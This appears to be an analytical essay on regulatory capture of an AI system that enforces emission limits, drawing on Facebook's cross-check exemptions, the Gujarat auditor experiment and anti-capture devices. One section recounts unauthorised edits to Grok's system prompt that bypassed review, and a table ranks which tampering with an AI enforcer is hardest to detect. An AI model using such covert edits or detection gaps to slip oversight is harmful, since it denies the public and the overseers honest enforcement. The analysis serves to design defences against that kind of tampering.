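In the clean-air case, the agency could use a single emission limit with a published 5% allowance and accept no explanations from operators. Maintainers would then have few ways to hide a favour, but the system would fine plants for every broken sensor. An AI enforcer that reads logs and weighs excuses is fairer to the plants, though outsiders can't see how it judges those excuses.

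Simple rules also tend to leave more decisions to officials. Haldane and Madouros want fewer and more experienced bank supervisors, with a smaller rulebook and more room for judgement. That might be good for banking, but it would restore the kind of discretion that automation took from officials. A government that simplified its AI enforcer and left the hard cases to inspectors would reduce the risk of capture among maintainers but increase it among inspectors.

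### Facebook's exemption list

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems to find and remove posts that break its rules. R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check* explains that the company built an exception called cross-check, or XCheck, to protect prominent accounts from mistaken removals by these systems. The exception grew to cover millions of people, and it often shielded users who had broken the rules.

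The Wall Street Journal revealed Facebook's cross-check programme in September 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, although Facebook had told the Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, that cross-check applied to only a "small number of decisions".

Scroll.in's *Facebook allows high-profile users to violate content rules* describes several degrees of exemption. Users in the lowest tier got an automatic appeal to Facebook employees, others had 24 hours to fix a post themselves, and some were on a "whitelist". DIGIT reported that whitelisted users faced no enforcement, and that people could qualify for the programme by being newsworthy, popular or "PR risky". In one case, it took more than a day before moderators could remove intimate images posted by the footballer Neymar, and 56 million users saw them.

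The automated system sometimes provided evidence against the exception. Election Law Blog quotes the Journal's account of a 2020 post by Donald Trump that the system scored 90 out of 100, meaning it very probably broke the rules. Facebook would have removed an ordinary user's post with that score after a single report, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, personally decided to leave Trump's up. A manager could see the score and wrote that the manual decision seemed less defensible, whereas an official who overrules their own first impression leaves no such record.

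But outsiders learned about cross-check from leaked internal documents, not from any pattern in the data. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*, an internal review had called the practice "not publicly defensible" in 2019, about two years before the leak. The same documents indicated that most of the flagged content never received the extra review supposed to justify leaving it up.

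The Oversight Board published its opinion in December 2022. Meta had told the board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. The board accepted that this was a real problem but found that Meta had chosen many of the protected users for business reasons. Meta took more than five days on average to decide about a protected user's post, which stayed up in the meantime.

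Meta gave the board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. It also didn't tell users that they were on the lists and, according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, refused to give the board complete data on who was. So even a reviewer the company had invited lacked the data it needed to measure how unequal the treatment was.

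The board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta publish criteria for the lists and hide the most serious violations during review. Meta defended cross-check as a way to prevent wrongful removals and promised improvements in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), a post it kept updating. It agreed to separate entries that protect business partnerships from those that protect human rights defenders, where possible. It only partly accepted that business considerations should play no role in reviewing content of public interest. In April 2024 Meta renamed the main part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

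On this evidence, Cross-check doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Meta was a private company enforcing its own rules, and judged by those rules, it did repeatedly divert enforcement. But the accounts don't show that the people who benefited sought the exemptions. KQED reports that Meta created the system largely to avoid a public-relations backlash, which is closer to the wish to avoid trouble that Yandle saw in regulators. Managers also approved the programme as policy, so the maintainers weren't departing from company policy. Cross-check does show that a fix for false positives can become a large exemption that outsiders don't know about.

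### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. It doesn't enforce rules, but its behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, a set of written instructions it receives before the user's message. An AI enforcer could have similar instructions. Twice in 2025, xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's system prompt without permission.

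In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that an xAI engineering lead blamed an employee for the change, which the company reversed as soon as users began pointing it out.

The other change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly, and xAI published its explanation within about two days.

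Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, with a log of changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could then read the instruction to be "extremely skeptical", which *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes.

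Publication did not end the trouble. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI later reversed further changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses.

Nothing public shows that either unauthorised change was capture. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out that xAI didn't say who was responsible for the May change, so the public can't tell whether an outside interest was involved. The February change favoured the company's founder. Still, the cases show that one person with access could change how a widely used system behaved, despite a review process meant to prevent it.

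The May change also shows that outsiders can notice altered instructions by their effects. xAI had not yet begun to publish Grok's instructions, but anyone on X could see its answers. The enforcer's decisions would be less visible, because each plant sees mainly its own fines.

The May change to Grok was discovered quickly, but it was clumsy enough to affect answers about unrelated subjects. If someone had made Grok slightly more sympathetic to one side of a dispute, users might never have noticed, and the case would not be on record. The quick discovery therefore doesn't show that such changes are usually easy to catch.

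### Which changes are harder to detect than an official's favour

The comparisons below are inferences from the tests and cases above. They assume that the agency keeps old versions and that someone independent can run them.

| Change by a maintainer | Compared with an official's favour | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the allowance for every plant at once | Easier to detect | One number differs between versions, and fines fall everywhere |
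| Raising it in small steps | Easier, but not from monthly figures | Comparing the newest version with a much older one shows the full change |
| Adding a plant to the exemption list | Easier | The list names the plant, and a rerun without the entry shows what it gained |
| Adding a lenient instruction | Easier | Anyone with access can read it |
| Relabelling training data | Uncertain | Nobody can read the effect in the weights, but reruns can measure it |
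| Training on records that the plants selected | Harder | Every record may be true |
| Dropping a test or leaving a bug unfixed | Harder | The system's behaviour doesn't change, so there is nothing to compare |
| Setting a sensor to read low | Harder | Every version receives the same false reading |

Even for the changes near the top of the table, a tester could show what the maintainer did but would still have to find out whether a plant was behind it. That is as hard to establish for a maintainer as for an official.

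The four premises therefore support only the conclusion that opacity makes capture easier when a maintainer does a favour by leaving something undone, choosing what the system learns from or corrupting what it measures. When a maintainer does a favour by changing the rules the system applies, a well-run agency is more likely to find it than one done by an inspector.

An agency loses most of that advantage if it keeps no old versions or lets nobody outside the team run them. Cross-check was only a list of names, which should be among the easiest changes to find, but the public learned of it only through leaked documents.

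## How capture could be prevented

Whether someone can capture the maintainers of an AI enforcer depends partly on how the agency runs it, for instance whether it keeps old versions and lets outsiders test them. Moss and Carpenter take a similar view of regulators in general. They treat the fact that some agencies resist industry pressure better than others as a reason to think prevention works and as a source of ideas for it. They suspect that most American agencies suffer only from weak capture, because courts, the press and the duty to consult the public have limited it all along.

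Part of this optimism rests on how rarely anyone has proved strong capture, but their standard of proof is so demanding that researchers could miss a badly captured agency. Comparisons between agencies are more useful, but they depend on a view of the public interest. In one chapter of their book, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar finds that three public health agencies kept more distance from the industries they regulate than the federal firearms bureau kept from gun dealers. He credits the health agencies' scientific expertise. Wallach objects that Cuéllar assumes one of these agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, was right to try to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, and says too little about Philip Morris's later lobbying for such regulation.

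Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, argues that efforts to limit capture are much older than the theory. Earlier American reformers did not use the word, but they knew that private interests could corrupt democratic institutions, and they designed much of their regulation to control corporate influence on public life. Their solutions tended to move the problem. For example, independent commissions reduced corruption in legislatures but then came under pressure themselves. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, compare this to a centuries-old game of cat and mouse. Automated enforcement could repeat this pattern, since it takes decisions away from inspectors and gives outsiders a reason to pressure maintainers instead. Remedies that protect maintainers may in turn move the pressure elsewhere.

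### Abolishing a captured enforcer

For a long time the usual remedy was the more drastic one of getting rid of regulation, on the reasoning that industries obtain it for their own benefit, as Stigler argued. Wallach points out that this had successes. In the 1970s the heads of the commissions that critics attacked came to accept the criticism and began to dismantle their own rules, and Congress followed. Novak considers the reforms shortsighted, but Wallach cites a consensus that the public gained from wider access to air travel, lower trucking rates and everyday long-distance calls.

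Those rules mostly kept out competitors or held up prices, so abolishing them hurt the firms they had protected. In cases of corrosive capture, abolishing the rules helps the firms. If the ten largest plants have secretly obtained a 12% allowance for sensor error, repealing the clean-air law would benefit them more than the allowance does.

A government could also keep the law and switch off the software. Inspectors would then go back to deciding each case themselves, with all the discretion that automation removed. Or the government could replace the staff, the contractor and the system. Moss and Carpenter mention two human-run agencies that governments replaced. The US Interior Department replaced the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and France replaced its drug regulator after a scandal over the medicine Mediator.

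Replacing an agency doesn't help if it was doing what voters wanted. Christopher Carrigan, whose chapter Wallach summarises, accepts that staff at the Minerals Management Service took bribes and lavish gifts. But he finds that the agency's main failing was to put energy production first, and that the public broadly supported this. A new agency would have faced the same demand.

Starting again after capture should be easier with software than with a human workforce, because the agency can restore the last version that an independent tester trusts. But it would lose every honest repair made since then, such as the correction for sensors that read high in freezing weather, and would have to test each one before putting it back. It would also still depend on the same sensors and plants for its data.

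If the founders have made the enforcer impossible to repeal or replace, as in the scheme Finnveden and colleagues describe, none of these options exists and the country would depend entirely on prevention.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on prevention comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment was run with the state's pollution regulator, which oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 the more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor measures emissions in three seasons and reports to the regulator, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

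This system already had several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (roughly $200–300), often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

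The researchers took all 473 plants that qualified in two industrial regions and assigned half of them at random to a new arrangement, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
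- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat measurement showed it was over. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

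Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so choosing more honest auditors doesn't explain the result.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in its own right. They also warn that the result may not carry over to other sectors or countries.

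The maintainers of an AI enforcer, and the director responsible for their work, are in the same position as the audited plants in Gujarat. If the director picks the firm that tests the system and can drop it the next year, the firm has the same reason to report good news as the plants' auditors did. A government could instead assign testers at random, pay them from a fund the agency doesn't control, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests.

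This would be harder than in Gujarat for two reasons. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but it may be impossible to take a second reading that shows whether a broken sensor or a dirty boiler caused a past spike. Random assignment would also offer little protection if only three firms could test an AI enforcer and all three hoped for contracts from the company that supplies the model.

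The same method could catch tampering that software tests miss. An unannounced visit to the chimney with a reference sensor would expose an installed sensor that a maintainer had set to read low.

### Evaluators who work inside the firm

A tester who sees the maintainers' work every day will understand it far better than one who visits three times a year, but she may also come to adopt their views. The US central bank had this problem with its bank supervisors. Beim (2014), a finance professor at Columbia University, told a Senate committee that William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, invited him in 2009 to do a project on systemic risk.

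Beim's report, which was not meant for the public, came out during a lawsuit. According to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014), one supervisor told the researchers of seeing capture "set in" within three weeks on the job. Some interviewees said supervisors were too deferential because they lacked seniority, training, experience and confidence.

Carmen Segarra, who filed the lawsuit, had worked for the New York Fed, which had offices inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded meetings there and claimed that the Fed fired her for following the report's recommendations when the Fed itself had not.

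Neither one supervisor's remark nor the interviews can show how many decisions changed. But the remark fits Kwak's account of influence through relationships, and three weeks is too short for a job offer or a bribe to explain it. If the interviewees were right about inexperience, moving supervisors out of the building would not have been enough. The Fed would also have needed senior people willing to argue with a bank.

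In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, as part of a call to slow the pace of AI development. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match that commitment.

Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an AI accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's audit system before the experiment.

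These promises cover companies that develop AI, not public bodies that use it to enforce rules, so they would apply at most to the supplier of an AI enforcer's model. The environment agency's thirty maintainers could still change thresholds, exemptions and training data with no outsider present.

### Paying someone to speak for the residents

The residents downwind lose partly because none of them has enough at stake to learn about sensor allowances. Daniel Schwarcz's *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014) examines ways to correct this problem. Under proxy advocacy, an independent government office represents the public in particular proceedings, as happened in many American states for electricity and other utility rates in the 1970s and 1980s. Tripartite programmes instead strengthen groups outside government, for example by giving them seats on an advisory panel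 or paying their costs.

In 1991 the Texas legislature set up an independent agency to advocate for insurance consumers. According to its *Our Mission*, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel reviews insurers' proposed rates, can formally object to them and can take part in rate hearings as a party. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, runs a programme in which consumer representatives attend its meetings.

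The Office of Public Insurance Counsel estimates that it saved Texans more than $3 million in 2024, about $2 for every $1 of its budget, though nobody can observe what insurers would have charged without it. Such an office can pursue savings that nobody would fight for alone. Spread over some 30 million Texans, this one comes to about ten cents each.

Schwarcz sees considerable potential in several of these programmes and thinks the two most successful kinds would work best together. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of his findings, success requires consumer representatives with a unified purpose and consumer organisations with both legitimacy and expertise. Gunnar Trumbull, whom they also cite, thinks that scattered interests are much better at organising than people commonly believe, and that their legitimacy gives them influence.

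An advocate also has to stay independent. In 2008 the staff of a Texas commission that reviews state agencies recommended abolishing the advocate's office and giving its work to a consumer representative inside the insurance department, whose decisions the representative would have had to question. Insurance Journal (2008) reports that the commission declined to support the plan.

In the clean-air case, a residents' advocate would mainly counter informational capture. She could demand the 750 cases that the trade association left out of its dataset, commission a benchmark with more real violations, and keep sending reports after a volunteer group would have given up. She would need access to the logs and would have to hire people who understand AI from the same small pool as everyone else. She might also push enforcement beyond what the law requires, perhaps encouraged by a company that sells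 filters.

### Critics inside the agency

*Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) discusses critics attached to a regulator. A contrarian has privileged access to the agency but is independent of it in budget, staff or priorities. Its job is to report what is going wrong, and it has the standing to make people listen. The paper identifies four kinds in financial regulation: ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers.

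They expect contrarians to help only modestly, and their main concern is regulators who fail to adapt to new risks, which can happen without capture. Contrarians may also help maintainers for a separate reason. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a weak regulator approves an argument to avoid admitting that they don't follow it. An engineer whose job is to question every lenient change can ask for a simpler explanation without embarrassment.

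Segarra's account of her dismissal, if accurate, shows why a contrarian needs independence. A maintainer who objects to the larger allowance on her own initiative can lose her job or her next promotion. A contrarian with her own budget and a fixed term is harder to punish, but she still works in the same office as the others and can come to share their outlook, as the Fed's supervisors apparently did.

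### Review by courts and by the government

Judges can strike down a captured decision, and they are probably harder to capture than regulators. Elizabeth Magill, whose chapter Moss and Carpenter summarise, notes that federal judges have life tenure and that courts are good at spotting decisions with weak reasoning or evidence. Her two reservations, both serious for maintainers, are that a court acts only after the decision has taken effect and only if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

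Court review alone would correct the enforcer's errors against the plants but leave most of its errors in their favour. A plant that is wrongly fined will sue, but residents can't easily challenge the system's failure to fine a plant, because they don't know about it. Maintainers who repair only what plants report create the same bias. A legislature could reduce the bias in court review by treating any change that affects all 400 plants as a new rule, which the agency must publish and explain, and by giving the residents' advocate the right to sue.

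The White House already reviews major federal regulations through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks agencies' estimates of costs and benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue in the same book that this office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. They want it to review agencies' failures to act as well, and to encourage agencies to re-examine old rules, so that firms would have to win the same favour repeatedly.

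Repeated review would be especially valuable with software, because a lenient setting stays in place until someone changes it. In the bribery example, an allowance that lasts three years is worth $150 million to the plants, and a lone maintainer would need a reward of more than $30 million to report a bribe. If a yearly review reliably caught the change, the allowance would be worth $50 million, and the reward would need to exceed $10 million.

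However, the reviewing office answers to the president. If the ruling faction wants its supporters' plants exempted, executive review gives it another way to exempt them.

### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period makes officials wait after they leave before they can work for the firms they dealt with. It is meant to prevent the kind of favouritism that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. A short one may have little effect. The engineer who gained $70,000 on average from leniency expected to earn the higher salary for ten years. If a two-year ban took away two of those years, she would still gain $56,000 on average.

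A long or broad ban on later employment would have more effect, but it would make the maintainer's job harder to fill. It would also remove a reason to be tough, because some SEC lawyers seem to have enforced strictly to impress future employers. The ban would have to cover the AI suppliers as well as the plants, because the suppliers are the most attractive employers.

McCarty suggests that agencies regulating complicated fields offer their key staff training and careers that don't depend on the industry. Maintainers could then earn promotion, and perhaps a salary closer to the industry's, without leaving public service. Higher pay alone may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

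Rotation moves staff to new work before they grow close to the people they deal with. In theory it also makes corrupt bargains harder to sustain, since a plant can't rely on the next engineer to keep them. The evidence that rotation works is poor. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant, and auditors still falsified readings, because the next auditor also depended on the plant for work. Among Dutch financial supervisors, identification with the industry did not fade with time in the job, so moving a former plant engineer to a new post might not change how she sees the plants.

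Rotation has another advantage for software, because a newcomer who takes over the exemption list will probably ask why each plant is on it. But rotation also loses expertise, since in a staff of thirty maintainers only one may understand why the cold-weather correction works.

### Several signatures and a public record

Requiring several people to approve a change makes bribery easier to deter, as the example with five maintainers showed. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort similarly argued that if several agencies each hold part of the information about a firm, none has much discretion to sell, and collusion costs more to arrange.

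Moss and Carpenter warn that this assumes regulators know enough to collude. In an industry as complicated as finance, officials may favour firms because they can't judge the information the firms give them. Splitting that information between two agencies could leave both weaker and more dependent on industry. The same could happen to a team of thirty if the agency divided it into groups that each understood only part of the AI enforcer.

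Signatures also protect only if the people who sign check what they are signing. Supervisors at the patent office mostly rubber-stamped examiners' decisions, and xAI said that whoever altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 had bypassed its review. An agency could design the system so that no update runs without approval from two people with different employers, although someone would still have the power to change that rule.

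The agency could let outsiders check its changes by publishing every new threshold, instruction and exemption, with the reason for it and a log of which plants or suppliers the maintainers had met. Scholars disagree about what such procedures do. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators impose them to keep control of officials who might otherwise serve an outside group's interests. Steven Croley argued in 2008 that they help weaker groups most, because firms and legislators can watch an agency closely without them, while journalists and campaigners rely on public notices.

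There is some evidence that publicity matters. Moss and Mary Oey found that three laws passed against well-organised opponents each followed alarming stories in the press. One was the Superfund law of 1980, which Congress enacted over the chemical industry's opposition after reports of toxic waste at Love Canal. Gordon and Hafer found that mine-safety regulators became more aggressive after widely reported disasters. These cases involved visible harm, however, and an allowance that rose by half a point a month would probably not get the same coverage.

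A public log can also help the plants. If it shows that the system discounts releases shorter than four minutes, a plant can keep its releases to three. The agency could give the residents' advocate such details at once and publish them later, but it would have to trust the advocate not to pass them on.

### What insulation costs

All of these measures keep outside interests away from the maintainers, but some of what those interests bring is useful. Tai argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that most proposals against capture overlook the information that industry produces when it hopes to sway a regulator.

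Tai's alternative is to start with policy tilted against industry and let industry's influence pull it back towards the middle. The government could appoint a regulator head who is sceptical of industry, or write a strict default into the law. One of his examples is the US Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, whose "hammer" provisions set a default policy that applied if the regulator missed its deadline. In his case studies, moving the starting point away from industry produced more information and left final policy further from what industry wanted. A few cases can't rule out other explanations, and Tai concedes that an industry might influence the people who set the starting point.

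A hammer provision, which sets a strict default that applies unless an agency acts, could help with the favours that are hardest to detect in an AI enforcer, those a maintainer grants by doing nothing. The clean-air law might say that the allowance for sensor error drops to 2% every January unless the agency publishes evidence for a higher figure. The plants would then pay for good studies of sensor error, and a maintainer who did nothing would make enforcement stricter. The studies might still be slanted, and honest plants would pay some wrongful fines if the evidence came late. The default also has to be in the founding rules, since otherwise the agency would be deliberately departing from them by applying it.

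Another drawback of insulating maintainers from influence is that nobody can correct them. If the legislature gave the thirty engineers permanent posts, a guaranteed budget and protection from ministers' instructions, they could refuse the ruler's illegal exemption. But they could also refuse a lawful one, or keep enforcing their own narrow reading of "start-up" after the public had turned against it.

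Protected staff may also act in their own interest, for example by rejecting a simpler system that needs fewer engineers, which would harm both the residents and the plants. Protecting individual decisions is therefore safer than protecting the people who make them. A minister should not be able to order the team to spare a particular plant, but a court should be able to reverse the team's decisions, the legislature to cut its budget in public, and the agency to dismiss an engineer for bad work.

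### The devices in the clean-air agency

The table applies the devices to the environment agency and its thirty maintainers. Only the first row has experimental evidence, which came from pollution auditors in Gujarat. The other rows are inferences from theory and from cases involving human officials.

| Device | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers assigned at random and paid from a common fund, with repeat checks on the software and at the chimneys | Hidden edits, false sensor readings and testers who please the agency | Testers who hope to work for the supplier |
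| Evaluators who work alongside the team | Changes that nobody outside would understand | Friendship and shared outlook |
| Residents' advocate | One-sided reports, datasets and benchmarks | Bribes, and pressure to be stricter than the law |
| Internal contrarian | Approval by people who don't understand what they approve | Gradual sympathy with colleagues |
| Court review | Changes with weak reasons or evidence | Fines that the system never issued |
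| Yearly review by another part of government | Favours that last for years | A ruling faction that wants the favour |
| Cooling-off period | Leniency in the hope of a job at a plant | Jobs at companies the ban doesn't name |
| Rotation | Long-running private deals | The outlook that staff bring with them |
| Two signatures from different employers | A bribe to one person | Signing without checking, and threats |
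| Public log of changes and contacts | Secret exemptions and thresholds | Informal conversations, and plants that exploit what they read |
| Strict default unless the agency shows evidence | Favours by doing nothing | Slanted evidence |

An agency could not afford to test every change independently. If thirty engineers make 40 changes a month between them and each test takes two days, the testers need 80 working days a month, or about four full-time staff. If the agency exempts minor changes to save money, someone has to decide which changes are minor, and a maintainer who wants to help a plant will try to get her change classed as minor. Testing a random sample of the minor changes would make this risky for her, just as repeat checks on 20% of audits made false reporting risky for auditors in Gujarat.

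Most of the devices also work only if someone honest acts on what they reveal. The Gujarat regulator often penalised plants once it had evidence against them, so better audits led to cleaner air. If the environment agency's director were working with the plants, the director might suppress an accurate report on the maintainers. The testers, the advocate and the contrarian would each need the right to take their findings to a court or a prosecutor without the director's permission.
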